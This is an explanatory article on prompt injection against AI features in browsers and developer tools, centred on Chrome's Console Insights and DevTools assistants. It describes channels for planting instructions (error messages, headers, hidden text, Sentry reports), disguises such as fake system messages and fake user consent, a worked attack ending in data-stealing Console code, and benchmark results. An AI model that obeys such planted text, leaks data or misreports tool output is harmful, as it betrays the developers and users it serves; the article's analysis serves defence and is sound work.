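# Prompt injection in AI features of browsers and developer tools, and whether it can cause real harm

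## Language models in developer tools and the question of real harm

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The attacker writes text that the model reads, and the model follows instructions in it that neither its user nor its developer intended. Browsers and programming tools are open to this attack because they now give language models error messages, logs and whole web pages to explain or act on, and strangers can write part of that material. What an attacker gains varies greatly, because some of these tools let the model only print text, while others let it run commands on a developer's computer.

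The question of harm came up early with Console Insights, a feature Google added to the developer tools in its Chrome browser in May 2024. It provides a button that sends an error message to Gemini, Google's language model, and prints an explanation underneath. Developers had to turn the feature on in the settings and, on first use, click through a privacy notice and a legal notice. Google's documentation, *Console insights*, listed two known issues: explanations could be wrong, and the feature, like many other applications of language models, was open to prompt injection. Google illustrated prompt injection with a screenshot of what it called a "harmless example".

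The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Understand errors and warnings better with Gemini*, was amused that the page carried such a warning. He asked whether anyone had "a theoretical attack that could actually cause real damage here".

Getting Gemini to print a silly sentence under an error message shows that the model will take instructions from the wrong person, but it does no harm by itself. To cause harm, the attacker needs something more from the tool. Google's warning doesn't help identify what that is, because its wording stays the same while the features change. A later version of the page, Google's *Understand errors and warnings better with console insights*, keeps both the warning and the example. Google's *AI assistance panel* has the same warning with another "harmless example", for a newer feature that can do considerably more than explain an error.

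### What happens when a developer clicks the button

DevTools, short for developer tools, are the browser panels that programmers use to inspect and debug web pages. Besides text and styling, a page contains JavaScript code, which runs in the visitor's browser and can fail. MDN's beginner introduction, *What are browser developer tools?*, describes the panels for a page's structure, network traffic and code. The Console panel lists the page's errors and messages, and lets the developer type JavaScript and run it on the open page. Basques explains in *Console overview* that the Console has full access to the page's window, so code run there can change the page.

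In Google's demonstration of Console Insights, the developer clicks in a search box, the drop-down menu fails to load, and the Console shows an error about a request to a different site. One of the web's basic security rules causes the error. Browsers separate sites by origin, which W3C's *Same Origin Policy* defines as the scheme, host and port of a web address (roughly "https", the site's name, and a connection number that most addresses leave out). Code from one origin may generally send information to another, but it may not read the response unless the other site allows it. Without that rule, any page a person opened could read her mail from a site where she was logged in.

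Many errors come with a stack trace, a list of the function calls that led to the failure, most recent first, usually with the file and line for each. MDN says browser errors can be "fairly cryptic", and a long stack trace doesn't help a beginner much, which is why the button exists.

When the developer clicks it, DevTools puts together a prompt, which is the text that a language model receives and responds to. The prompt contains a request that Google wrote in advance, the error message, and some related data such as the stack trace and source code. Gemini returns one answer, and the developer cannot ask a follow-up question, according to *How we introduced Gemini to Chrome DevTools* (Rudenko and Erdogmus, 2025).

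### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* in September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3. Goodside's experiments imitated a simple translation service, in which the software adds the user's text to the end of the developer's instruction to translate it into French and sends both to GPT-3 as a single string. Goodside's text told the model to output a taunt instead of translating, and GPT-3 did so even when the developer's instruction warned that the text might contain tricks of this kind.

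The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A carelessly written program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command instead can make the database delete a table. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with existing models.

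People often use the same name for jailbreaking, where a user talks a model into saying something its maker would rather it didn't. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, regards these as different issues and thinks the confusion does damage: developers who take prompt injection to mean jailbreaking conclude that it is the model vendor's embarrassment and none of their business. Something of this shows in the DevTools work too. Under the heading of prompt injection, Rudenko and Erdogmus describe an instruction that makes the assistant decline questions about religion, politics and other sensitive topics. That may keep users from wandering off the subject, but it does little about a web page that contains instructions about debugging. (They also describe checks on the code that the model writes, which are more to the point.)

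In Goodside's example, which is direct prompt injection, the attacker and the user are the same person, so there is often nobody else in the conversation to hurt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that someone other than the user has put in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or a log. "The attacker never touches the prompt interface", as Brave, the browser company, wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* (2026). The attacker may have written the text weeks earlier and need not know who will run into it. The victim is an ordinary user who asked for something like a summary.

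"Attacker's text" means any words in the model's input that an attacker was able to write, whether or not the model follows them. With Console Insights, the developer clicks a button and doesn't type a question, so attacker's text can only arrive with the error and the data around it.

### What an attacker needs besides a compliant model

Even if a model follows an attacker's instructions, Willison argues that the attacker can steal data only when three conditions hold at once. The model must have access to private data, be exposed to the attacker's text, and have a way to send data to a place the attacker controls (exfiltration). Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

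Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to gather the contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the sender. The attack works because the assistant can read mail from strangers, access the user's inbox, and send messages. Removing any one of these abilities stops the theft. If the assistant processes mail only from trusted senders, it never reads the instructions. If it runs in a test environment without real data, it has no private mail to forward. If a person must approve each draft, they can stop the message from being sent, provided they read it.

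The condition people are most likely to overlook is a way to send stolen data out, because it doesn't require an obvious "send" command. Willison points out that loading an image from a web address is enough, since the address can contain the data. A link also works if the user clicks on it. A feature that seems only to display answers could therefore meet the condition, depending on what kinds of content it displays.

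The trifecta covers only theft, a gap that Willison (2025) acknowledged that November in *Prompt injection*. An attacker who gets a model to delete files or publish a bad change to a program has done damage without stealing anything. Meta addresses this by widening the trifecta's last condition. Its rule allows an agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf, to have no more than two of these properties in a session unless somebody supervises it: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can "change state or communicate externally". Changing state means making a lasting change, such as to a file or an account setting.

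Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's original diagram labelled the overlap between untrustworthy input and the power to change things as "safe". He thought that pair could do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule counts access to any sensitive system, so an agent without such access can only change things that don't matter much to its user. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

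I think it is fair to call this partly a dispute about words.

On Ayzenberg's reading, an agent that can wipe a developer's laptop already has access to a sensitive system, so the rule applies to it. But a developer checking a tool against the list may well check only whether it holds private data and stop there if it doesn't. So it is better to treat direct damage as a separate condition, which requires an attacker's text to reach a model that can run code or change something the victim cares about. Running code is the worst case because a program on the victim's machine can usually read files and send them elsewhere, which also supplies the missing parts of the trifecta.

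### Four kinds of feature

Whether prompt injection can cause real harm depends largely on whether the model is an agent, meaning a language model that can call tools and take several steps on its own. A tool is an operation that the surrounding software carries out at the model's request. For example, a developer might ask why a menu is cut off at the edge of the screen. The model writes JavaScript to measure the menu, and the software runs it and returns the measurements. The model uses these to choose what to check next, and the process repeats until it has an answer.

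The features in browsers and developer tools fall into four kinds, in order of what the model can do:

- Features that only explain, such as Console Insights, take in an error or a log and print an answer for the developer to read.
- Assistants that control the inspected page or browser can also run code there, as Gemini does in the DevTools panel that Google's *Chat with AI assistance* describes as a chat with "an AI agent".
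- Browser assistants that act across websites open pages, click and fill in forms for the user, sometimes on sites where the user is logged in.
- Coding agents read and edit code and can run commands on a developer's machine or server.

Browsers separate websites by origin, which stops one site's code from reading another site's data. Letting an assistant act across websites matters because it can read data from both, such as a product review on one site and the user's mail on another. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), writing for Chrome's security team, calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to all browsers with agents and says it can appear in user reviews.

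The boundaries between the four are not firm, partly because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines it as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. It lets a developer connect tools from different makers to the same agent. Willison worries about this because one tool may bring in private data and another the attacker's text, and no single vendor is in a position to notice. iO's *Chrome DevTools for agents* describes a program that uses MCP to let a coding agent read errors and logs from a live Chrome browser without the developer's involvement. A console error that Console Insights would only explain can therefore reach a model that runs commands. So can fake error reports that an outsider sends to Sentry, a service that monitors websites for faults. The coding agent in Meta's example can access and change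 production systems but takes no untrustworthy input. If such an agent also reads error reports from the open web, it combines all three.

### What counts as harm

Google distinguishes between what an AI feature says and what it does. Chromium's *Chrome DevTools Frontend Security Policy & Threat Model*, which sets the rules for security reports about DevTools, classes prompt injection and incorrect AI output as functional bugs. They count as vulnerabilities only if the injection crosses from one origin to another or executes unauthorised commands through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), the interface programs use to inspect and control Chrome. Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome* describes a similar division for Chrome's AI features in general, where users report odd answers with the feedback button and actions they didn't ask for are security issues.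 Meta also lists misinformation in an agent's response among the lower-consequence outcomes.

This is a sensible way to decide which bugs to fix first, but it is incomplete as a definition of harm. Greshake and colleagues count manipulated answers as a threat in their own right, because people tend to trust a model's confident tone. Such answers can also lead people to take harmful actions. If an attacker's text leads Gemini to recommend a "fix" and the developer pastes it into the Console, the code runs with full access to the page. Chromium places this outside its threat model as social engineering, which means tricking a person instead of a machine, but the developer can still lose their account.

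From here on, an attack counts as harmful if it causes a person or organisation a loss beyond a wrong or odd answer. Such losses include stolen data or money, deleted files, altered accounts and an attacker's code running on someone's machine. A misleading explanation is harmful only if somebody acts on it and loses something as a result. That kind of attack is less likely to succeed, because the attacker has to influence a person as well as the model.

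## How an attacker's text reaches the model and why the model may obey it

These losses can happen only if the attacker's text gets into the model's input. Browsers and developer tools have at least seven channels it can come through. An attacker can write to most of them for almost nothing, and the harder part is usually getting the right person's tool to read the text.

### Seven ways in

**Error messages** often repeat text that a user supplied, because showing the date that failed is more helpful than just saying "invalid date". Chrome does the same when JavaScript can't parse a piece of data, quoting a few characters of it in the error. Anyone who can fill in a form can supply such text. But a console message appears only in the browser that ran the page, so a stranger who types an odd username sees the error in his own console. The text reaches the developer only if the website stores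 it and shows it again, as it does with reviews and profile names, so that the error occurs when the developer loads the page, or if the attacker sends the developer a link with the text in the address.

The Console Insights prompt has room for a fairly detailed instruction. The code that builds it, from Chromium (2023), the open-source project behind Chrome, limits the message, the stack trace and the nearby source code to 1,000 characters each, or about 160 English words.

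**Source comments** are notes that programmers leave for each other in code. The browser ignores them when it runs the code, but DevTools includes them when it copies the text around an error, so the language model reads them. Most websites use free software packages written by strangers, and a package's author, or anyone whose change the author accepts, can put instructions in a comment. This takes patience, and the error then has to occur close to the comment. The attack is much easier against a coding agent, which reads whole files. Anyone can publish a project with instructions in its README, the introductory file, and wait for somebody to use an agent on it.

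Third-party scripts, which sites load for advertising, visitor statistics or chat windows, can write any text to the Console. An attacker who controls such a script has little need for prompt injection, because the script already runs with the site's own privileges and can read what visitors type. Prompt injection would add a path from the page into the developer's tools. It is more useful to an attacker whose advertisement runs in a frame (a page inside the page). If the frame comes from another origin, the browser keeps its script out of the surrounding page, but by default its messages still appear in the same Console list. Where an advertising network lets customers run their own scripts, anyone who buys an ad can put text in front of developers who have the Console open when the ad loads.

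**Response headers** are short labelled lines that a server sends with a file, such as the file's type. When an error concerns a network request, Console Insights adds the request's address, the headers in both directions and the status, such as "404 Not Found". Whoever runs the responding server chooses most of this text. Even when the same-origin policy stops the page's code from reading another site's response, as in Google's demonstration, DevTools can copy that response's headers into Gemini's prompt. Chromium's code defines a filter that drops cookies, login credentials and any header whose name begins with "x-". This helps keep the developer's secrets out of the prompt, but an attacker can still put text in an ordinary header.

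**Hidden page text** can come from anyone who owns a web page, can post formatted text on someone else's, or can send an email. Brave put invisible text in a page, using white letters on white or characters with no width, and asked Tabstack, Mozilla's cloud service that lets agents browse the web, to summarise the page. The agent went to a form on a site the testers controlled, filled in the conversation so far and submitted it, without ever writing a summary. In DevTools, Google lets developers start a chat with its newer assistant from a page element, a network request or a source file, any of which may also contain text the developer hasn't noticed.

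**Server logs** can contain text written by any visitor. A typical web server records a line for each request, with the address requested and, from the request headers, the referring page and the browser's name. The visitor's software supplies all three, so an attacker can plant text with a single request and no account. Usually nobody reads the line until something breaks and a developer pastes part of the log into a chat or asks an agent to find the cause.

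**Telemetry endpoints** are addresses to which visitors' browsers send error reports. The site gives every visitor the address and a public key, which the monitoring service Sentry calls a DSN (Data Source Name). The key shows which project a report belongs to but doesn't identify who wrote it, so anyone can copy it from the page and send a fake report containing any text they choose. This is probably the best of the seven for an attacker who wants to reach a coding agent, because the report joins the queue of faults that developers ask agents to fix. Researchers have tried it on agents that read Sentry reports.

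### How the pieces become one sequence

Console Insights builds its prompt by simply joining pieces of text. It starts with a fixed sentence asking for an explanation of the error, then adds the message and stack trace between two lines of three backticks, which programmers use to set off code. Next it adds the nearby code and the network request, each with a short introduction and its own backticks. The function that prepares the message only cuts it to length, so if the message contains three backticks, the quotation appears to end early and the text after them looks like part of Google's request.

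Chat applications and agents have a more elaborate arrangement. Suppose a developer asks an agent why the checkout page fails, and the agent fetches an error report:

1. The application keeps a list of messages. Each has some content and a role: "system" for the standing instructions, "user" for the developer's question, "tool" for the report.
2. A template turns the list into one long text, with special markers that show where each message begins and whose it is.
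3. The software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number.
4. The model calculates a likely next token from the whole sequence, adds it to the end, and repeats.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, says that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens" and that the model only continues it. The markers that separate messages are also tokens. In the format that OpenAI (2025) documents for its gpt-oss models, token 200006 marks the start of a message and 200007 marks its end. OpenAI also ranks conflicting instructions by authority: system first, then developer, user, the model's own earlier output and, last, tool output. A web page or error report that a tool fetches should therefore have the least authority of anything in the sequence.

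But the model learns this order in training, and no separate software checks each instruction against it. If an attacker types out the characters of a marker, careful software will encode them as ordinary text, so the attacker can't insert the real one. But the software can't stop the attacker's text from looking like a marker or sounding like something a user would write.

Inside a language model, instructions and data mix. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and at every layer each position takes in a weighted sum of vectors from the positions before it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, divide that sum in two for a position *c* that affects a decision, such as whether to call a tool:

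new vector at *c* = Σ (over trusted positions *j*) α*cj* · W*hj* + Σ (over untrusted positions *j*) α*cj* · W*hj*

Here *hj* is the vector at position *j*, W is a table of numbers fixed in training, and α*cj* is the weight that position *c* gives to position *j*. The model computes these weights from the text. Training can make the weights on untrusted text small in the cases that matter, but nothing in a standard model forces them to zero. Setting them to zero everywhere would also stop the model from summarising web pages, because it does that using the untrusted part of the sum.

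Pant and colleagues also argue that no defence inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection. One step in their argument is a limit on how reliably anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text using the model's internal state. If both kinds of text are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both kinds produce the same distribution of internal states and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. With a hypothetical TV of 0.98, even the best guesser would be wrong 1% of the time. The other step is that developers can train a model on only finitely many examples, while an attacker can rephrase or encode the same request in endless ways.

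This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Pant and colleagues assume that the states overlap deep inside the model and prove it only for the initial vectors, where the word "the" has the same vector wherever it comes from. They show that a model can't be guaranteed to make the same decisions when an attacker changes a text's encoding but not its meaning. That property is a slightly odd measure of security, since a model that hands over a file whenever a web page contains a request for it, in any encoding, would have it. The result also doesn't establish how often a model would fail, which could be one time in three or one in a billion. The argument is still a reason not to rely on the model alone for a product's safety, and Pant and colleagues exempt systems where a separate program decides which tool calls to allow.

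WebMCP is a way for websites to offer tools to agents in the browser. In its security guidance for WebMCP, Google (2026) tells developers that nobody can guarantee safety inside a language model. A website can mark a tool's output as untrusted, which Google calls a "hint". The mark gives the agent a reason to examine the text more closely, but the text still goes to the model.

### Measuring the separation

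How often models confuse the two is something experiments can answer. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed the first formal measure. Their test gives a model a task and some data, and slips an unrelated question into one or the other. In one case the task is to say whether a passage about a failed product launch is positive or negative, and the passage ends with a request for the name for a group of crows. If the answer contains the word "murder", the model has answered the question when it should only have judged the passage's tone. The score is:

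separation = questions answered in the instructions but not in the data ÷ questions answered in the instructions

Dividing by the questions a model can answer at all keeps a weak model from getting credit for ignorance.

Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 such tests. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, below the older GPT-3.5's 56.6%, perhaps because a more capable model can more easily do both things at once. The scores partly reflect the set-up, because the tests put the data in the user's message, and makers train their models to do what users ask. A prompt with clear labels and a warning raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had helped write the tests, which may have given it an advantage. Further training raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they then answered only 50.0% of the questions they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%.

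*Control Illusion* (2025) looked at the step above, where a system instruction conflicts with a user's. Even when the prompt stated which instruction had priority, GPT-4o, the best of six models on simple instructions, followed that instruction in 63.8% of its responses.

Those models are now old. The most useful test of current models is *IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer. They ran 32 model configurations through 2,688 scenarios, five times each. In 1,824 of these scenarios, a tool returns something the user needs, such as an email, a web page, a support ticket or a project's README, with an instruction added to it. The model passes if it doesn't follow that instruction. The average pass rate was 69.6%, compared with 84.6% when the conflict was between a user and the system instructions. So across these models and scenarios, the models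 followed the added instruction roughly three times in ten.

Scores varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every tool scenario in every run, while the open model Qwen 3 235B passed 5.4%. An attacker could still succeed against Claude Opus 4.6, because the test uses a fixed set of phrasings and a real attacker can keep trying new ones. But "language models can't separate instructions from data" is too crude a summary by 2026, since some models do it very well on ordinary attempts.

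Warnings help some models much more than others. The average was 63.4% when the system instructions didn't cover whether to trust tool output, and 76.2% when they included a detailed warning about prompt injection. The detailed warning raised Grok 4.20 from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Nova 2 Lite only from 31.6% to 35.2%. Developers can't know how much a warning helps without testing it on the model they use.

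### Why a label may not hold

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three reasons a model might follow the wrong instruction: it misses one of the instructions, it sees both but ranks them wrongly, or it reasons correctly but still produces the wrong answer. A pass-or-fail test records the same failure in all three cases.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the trouble often starts earlier, when the model misjudges whose text it is reading. To test this, they wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles. They then trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to tell from a model's internal state which markers surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers.

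They then gave the probe real user messages wrapped in the markers for tool output. In four open models, the probe still rated the text as 76–88% likely to be the user's, and never more than 20% likely to be a tool's. Writing style had much the same effect inside the model as the official markers, and usually outweighed them when the two conflicted.

A second experiment connects this to attacks. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page that contained an instruction to upload a private file. They kept the instruction fixed and varied only the words around it, using 212 templates, some of which claimed outright that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack worked 2% of the time when the instruction scored as least user-like on the probe and 70% of the time when it scored as most user-like. Most of this difference came from the surrounding words. Some templates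 may also persuade in other ways, so how user-like the instruction seemed may not be the whole cause.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act. Ye and colleagues added text in that style to the web page, arguing that the upload was fine. A fake user request alone had worked 0–2% of the time on all but one of the models (26% on the smallest gpt-oss model). Adding the fake reasoning raised success to between 56% and 70%. In a related test on harmful chat requests, justifications that made no sense, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Rewriting the same argument in a different style cut success from 61% to 10%.

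If the label is too weak, developers can build it into every token. An ordinary model starts from the same vector for a word whether it appears in an instruction or in data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vectors of all data tokens by a fixed angle, so the model can distinguish the two from the first layer on. The application decides which text to rotate, and an attacker can't write anything that undoes it. Models with this change scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher on the crow-style test than ordinary models given the same training. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, but only from 45% to 36% on a harder set. The models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the application has to know in advance which text is data. Still, the result suggests that much of the weakness comes from how models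 are built today and that better designs can reduce it. The remaining attacks show that a reliable label is not enough, since the model must also learn never to act on text labelled as data.

### Disguises

Attackers have four main ways of presenting an instruction. The simplest is an open command, with no explanation of why it is there. In McCauley and colleagues' test, models resisted 75.4% of the instructions that simply came after the genuine content.

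A fake system message imitates the structure of the conversation, so that the data seems to have ended and someone with more authority to be speaking. Adding this formatting lowered resistance to 69.6%. When the attacker also acknowledged the genuine content and then asked the model to pause its task, resistance fell to 64.0%. More disguise doesn't help the attacker against every model. Nova 2 Lite resisted 46.2% of the plain instructions and 12.4% of the most elaborate ones, while Grok 4.20's resistance rose from 50.6% to 77.2%.

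In a fake remedy, the attacker presents the harmful step as the solution to a problem. This suits developer tools especially well because the developer wants a fix and expects it to involve running code. An error message that includes a fix looks normal, since many real ones do.

The last disguise is a false claim that the user wrote the text, has already agreed to it, or doesn't want the agent to ask. In 24% of Ye and colleagues' templates, the instruction was said to come from the user. These templates made up all of the top 5% when ranked by the probe's score for how user-like the instruction was. Brave's hidden text in the Tabstack test also included an instruction not to ask for confirmation, which the agent followed.

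Real attacks mix these freely. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* analyzes an email that the security firm wrote to attack Anthropic's browser assistant of that name. The email began with a friendly invitation and stray formatting codes that made it appear to be over. The assistant viewed pages through screenshots, which would not show the white-on-white text further down, so the email next included an image with a request to switch to a tool that reads the page's text. That text contained a fake earlier reply from the assistant, then a fake request from the user for help debugging a supposedly harmless script. The script's address resembled that of a popular service that delivers JavaScript modules to websites, but belonged to the attackers. Ordinary-looking pieces of an email page surrounded all of this. Writing the email took some skill and a good deal of observation beforehand, but it can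 be sent again with no extra work.

### Outcomes

Disguise has little to do with how much damage follows, which depends on what the feature can do.

| Outcome | What the feature must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading answer | Print text | An explanation recommends a harmful "fix" |
| Data leak | Read private data, and load an address, show a link or send something | An agent submits the conversation through a form |
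| Script in a page | Run JavaScript in the open page | An assistant runs an attacker's script while "debugging" |
| Action on another site | Use sites where the user is logged in | A page's text leads an assistant to change an account |
| Command execution | Run programs on a computer or server | A fake error report leads a coding agent to install something |

Models don't resist all of these equally. In McCauley and colleagues' test, they refused 94.0% of the time to close support tickets that the user hadn't mentioned and 86.8% of the time to reveal the details of another ticket, but only 45.4% of the time to misreport what the tool had returned. Models seem more likely to comply when the request looks milder. This may be because makers train their models against conspicuous misdeeds, and McCauley and colleagues say they can't rule out some overlap between such training and their scenarios.

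Features that only explain are exposed to the outcome that models resist least, a bad answer, but a person still has to act on that answer for it to cause harm. An attacker targeting an agent has to get past more resistance, but may then need nobody's help to cause harm.

### What the odds amount to

A low success rate can still be worth an attacker's while if there are many targets. For one target, the attack has to get through three stages:

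P(success) = P(read) × P(obey) × P(not stopped)

P(read) is the chance that the tool puts the attacker's text into the model's input. P(obey) is the chance that the model then follows it, and P(not stopped) is the chance that no permission prompt, filter or suspicious developer then stops the attack. With invented values of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5, the product is 0.005, or one in 200, so an attacker who targets 2,000 developers can expect 10 successes.

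Because the factors are multiplied, halving the chance that the tool reads the text reduces the risk as much as halving the chance that the model obeys it, and is often easier. The factors also vary by route. P(read) may be high for a fake error report, because developers send agents to look at such reports, and close to zero for a comment deep in a software package.

An attacker can also try the same target again. If each attempt works with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

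1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an invented *p* of 1% and 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A hundred attempts are realistic against a telemetry endpoint, because sending another report takes almost no effort. They aren't realistic against Console Insights, because a developer has to click for each attempt.

The 63% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the same 1% is an average across targets, and each attempt works 10% of the time on one target in ten and never on the rest. After 100 attempts, the attack will have succeeded against nearly all of the weak targets and none of the others, so the chance for a target picked at random is about 10%. Differences like this between targets always make the chance lower than the formula gives. Sending the same text to the same model repeatedly may achieve very little.

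An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Wording alone caused the gap between 2% and 70% in Ye and colleagues' experiment. An attacker can test wordings on a private copy of the tool and send only one that works, so the first attempt the victim receives may already have a high *p*.

Defenders can also change the odds in the middle of a campaign. Brave reported the Tabstack attack to Mozilla on 13 May 2026, and by 1 June Mozilla had a fix, which Brave checked. After that, attempts with the same text presumably had a much smaller chance of working. If the outcomes for the 2,000 developers were independent, the chance that the attack failed on all of them would be less than one in 20,000. But if they all use one product with one model, a single update could protect them all, and until it arrives, a wording that works on one may work on most. The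 expected number of developers affected is still 10 if the average odds are right, but the actual number could easily be zero or several hundred.

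## Attacks on assistants that only explain errors

Willison asked in 2024 for a theoretical attack on Console Insights that could cause real damage. Such an attack is possible, but Gemini can only print text under an error, so the developer has to carry out the last step by following advice in that text to paste code, install a package or visit a website.

### What Console Insights sends and shows

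When the developer clicks, the browser sends Google the console message with any stack trace, nearby source code and related network request. Google's explanation appears below the error a few seconds later. The developer can rate it, open a list of the data used to generate it, or search the web instead.

According to Google's *data usage and enterprise controls*, DevTools withholds the response body and sensitive headers. But Chromium's code copies the request's full URL, and some websites put secrets there, such as the token in a password-reset link. A key left in the source code can also end up in the prompt if the error occurs near it. Google may keep this data for up to 18 months and let human reviewers read it, which is a reason to be careful with confidential work. To steal any of it, though, an attacker would need a way to get the data out.

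The source code in the prompt comes from the place where the error arose. Websites usually compress their code before publishing it, which removes the comments, but if DevTools can find a source map, the prompt contains the original code. A comment by the author of a software package can therefore reach Gemini even when the code that visitors download no longer includes it.

Since 2024, it has become possible to start the assistant without a click. In Chromium's 2025 code, hovering over an error can prompt a smaller model on the developer's own computer to write a short summary. This works only if the developer has downloaded the model (about 4 GB) and hasn't turned the summaries off. Clicking "Tell me more" then sends the data to Google for the full explanation.

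The smaller model gets the same prompt as Gemini, including any attacker's text. Mint Security's *Beware of the tiny agents in your browser* describes tests of Gemini Nano, the model behind Chrome's built-in AI, with instructions planted in web pages. One way of disguising the instructions failed in all five attempts, but others worked every time. The attacks did harm through tools that Mint Security had connected to the model for filling in forms and sending data. The hover summary has no tools and appears as plain text, so an attacker can do little more than make it show a misleading sentence or two.

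Google has also added a list called "Sources and related content", which the May 2025 version of its documentation did not mention. In Chromium's code, the list appears when Gemini's answer draws on Google Search. Apart from links to Google's own help pages and terms, the links in this list are the only ones a developer can click in an explanation. Releasebot's *Google Chrome Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reposts Google's notes for Chrome 155 to 158, lists no further change to Console Insights.

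### A worked attack

Suppose a small online shop lets customers attach a delivery note to an order. The shop displays these notes safely, so a customer can't use one to run a script on its admin page. But when the admin page fails to process a note, the shop's code logs a Console error that includes the note.

1. The attacker places an order. The note contains something that makes processing fail, followed by text meant for a language model.
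2. A developer who is logged in as an administrator opens the list of orders, sees the error and clicks the button.
3. DevTools cuts the message to 1,000 characters and puts it into the prompt.
4. Gemini follows the attacker's text. It gives a confident but false diagnosis and a short piece of JavaScript that supposedly repairs the order.
5. The developer pastes the code into the Console. It runs in the admin page with the developer's login, reads other customers' orders and sends them to the attacker.

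The developer makes no mistake until the fifth step, since the button is meant for requesting explanations. Google's documentation and Chromium's code support the first three steps, if the shop writes its errors this way. The last two are inferences. Google's "harmless example" shows that outside text can steer Gemini, but not that Gemini would write code to steal orders. A request that looks less suspicious would probably be more likely to work.

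The developer may also read the note and notice that it contains instructions for an AI, since the explanation appears directly below the error. Text in a response header or a source comment is less conspicuous. DevTools lists all four kinds of input under "Data used to understand this message", and the developer can open each one as plain text, but the list is closed by default.

Some invented numbers give an idea of the odds. Suppose the attacker leaves notes at 1,000 shops, and in 100 of them a developer clicks the button on the resulting error. Gemini complies three times in ten, which was roughly the average across models in HiddenLayer's test of instructions in tool output, and one developer in 20 pastes the code:

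1,000 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5

The attacker can expect one or two successes. The figure of 100 clicks may be too high, because the button works only for developers who have signed in to Chrome, set DevTools to US English and turned the feature on, and organisations can disable it by policy. Even so, one shop's customer records may justify the effort of entering 1,000 delivery notes, particularly if the attacker automates it.

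### What each route needs from the developer

Pasted code is one of five ways in which an explanation might lead to harm.

| Route | What the developer must still do | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| False diagnosis | Believe it and change the website | Explanations can be wrong, and attacker's text can steer them | The change is useful to the attacker |
| Malicious package | Install it | Explanations can contain code | Gemini recommends the attacker's package |
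| Code for the Console | Paste it and run it | The code gets full access to the page, and experienced users see no warning about pasting | Gemini prints the attacker's code |
| Phishing link | Copy an address, or open a link in the list of sources | DevTools turns links in Gemini's text into plain text | The attacker's page gets into the list of sources |
| Leak through the answer | Copy private data to a place the attacker can read | DevTools loads no images from Gemini's text | No automatic way out remains |

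A false diagnosis is the easiest result for an attacker to get, but also the hardest to exploit. In Google's demonstration, the browser stops a page from reading another site's response. An manipulated assistant could advise the developer to fix this by letting every website read the server's responses. To exploit that advice, the attacker would need the developer to publish the change without a teammate objecting, and would then have to find out that it had happened. Language models sometimes give advice like this without any attacker, so a team that reviews its changes already has some protection.

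The package is more serious because its code can run outside the browser. Programmers install packages with a single command, and a package can run code during installation or when a project first loads it. That code usually has the developer's permissions, so it can read files and keys that a web page can't. The attacker has to publish the package first, which is free on the large public registries. An error about a missing component makes it natural for Gemini to recommend one. A developer who looks the package up may notice that it is a week old and has no users, but a developer busy fixing a fault may not check.

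### Pasting code into the Console

Attackers were persuading people to paste code into the Console long before language models could write it. Google calls this self-XSS, short for self cross-site scripting. Ordinary cross-site scripting uses a flaw in a website to run an attacker's code in other people's browsers, but self-XSS can work without such a flaw because the victim runs the code. Attackers typically promise a hidden feature or a way to hack into an account, or they pretend the code is a security test or a bug fix. The code can take over the victim's account on the site where they run it.

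Chrome DevTools guards against this by blocking inexperienced users from pasting code into the Console and showing a warning until they type "allow pasting". Users don't see the warning if their Console history has at least five commands or if they have already typed the phrase in that browser profile. Most people who would click a button to explain a JavaScript error have probably run five commands, so the warning likely protects few of the developers this attack targets.

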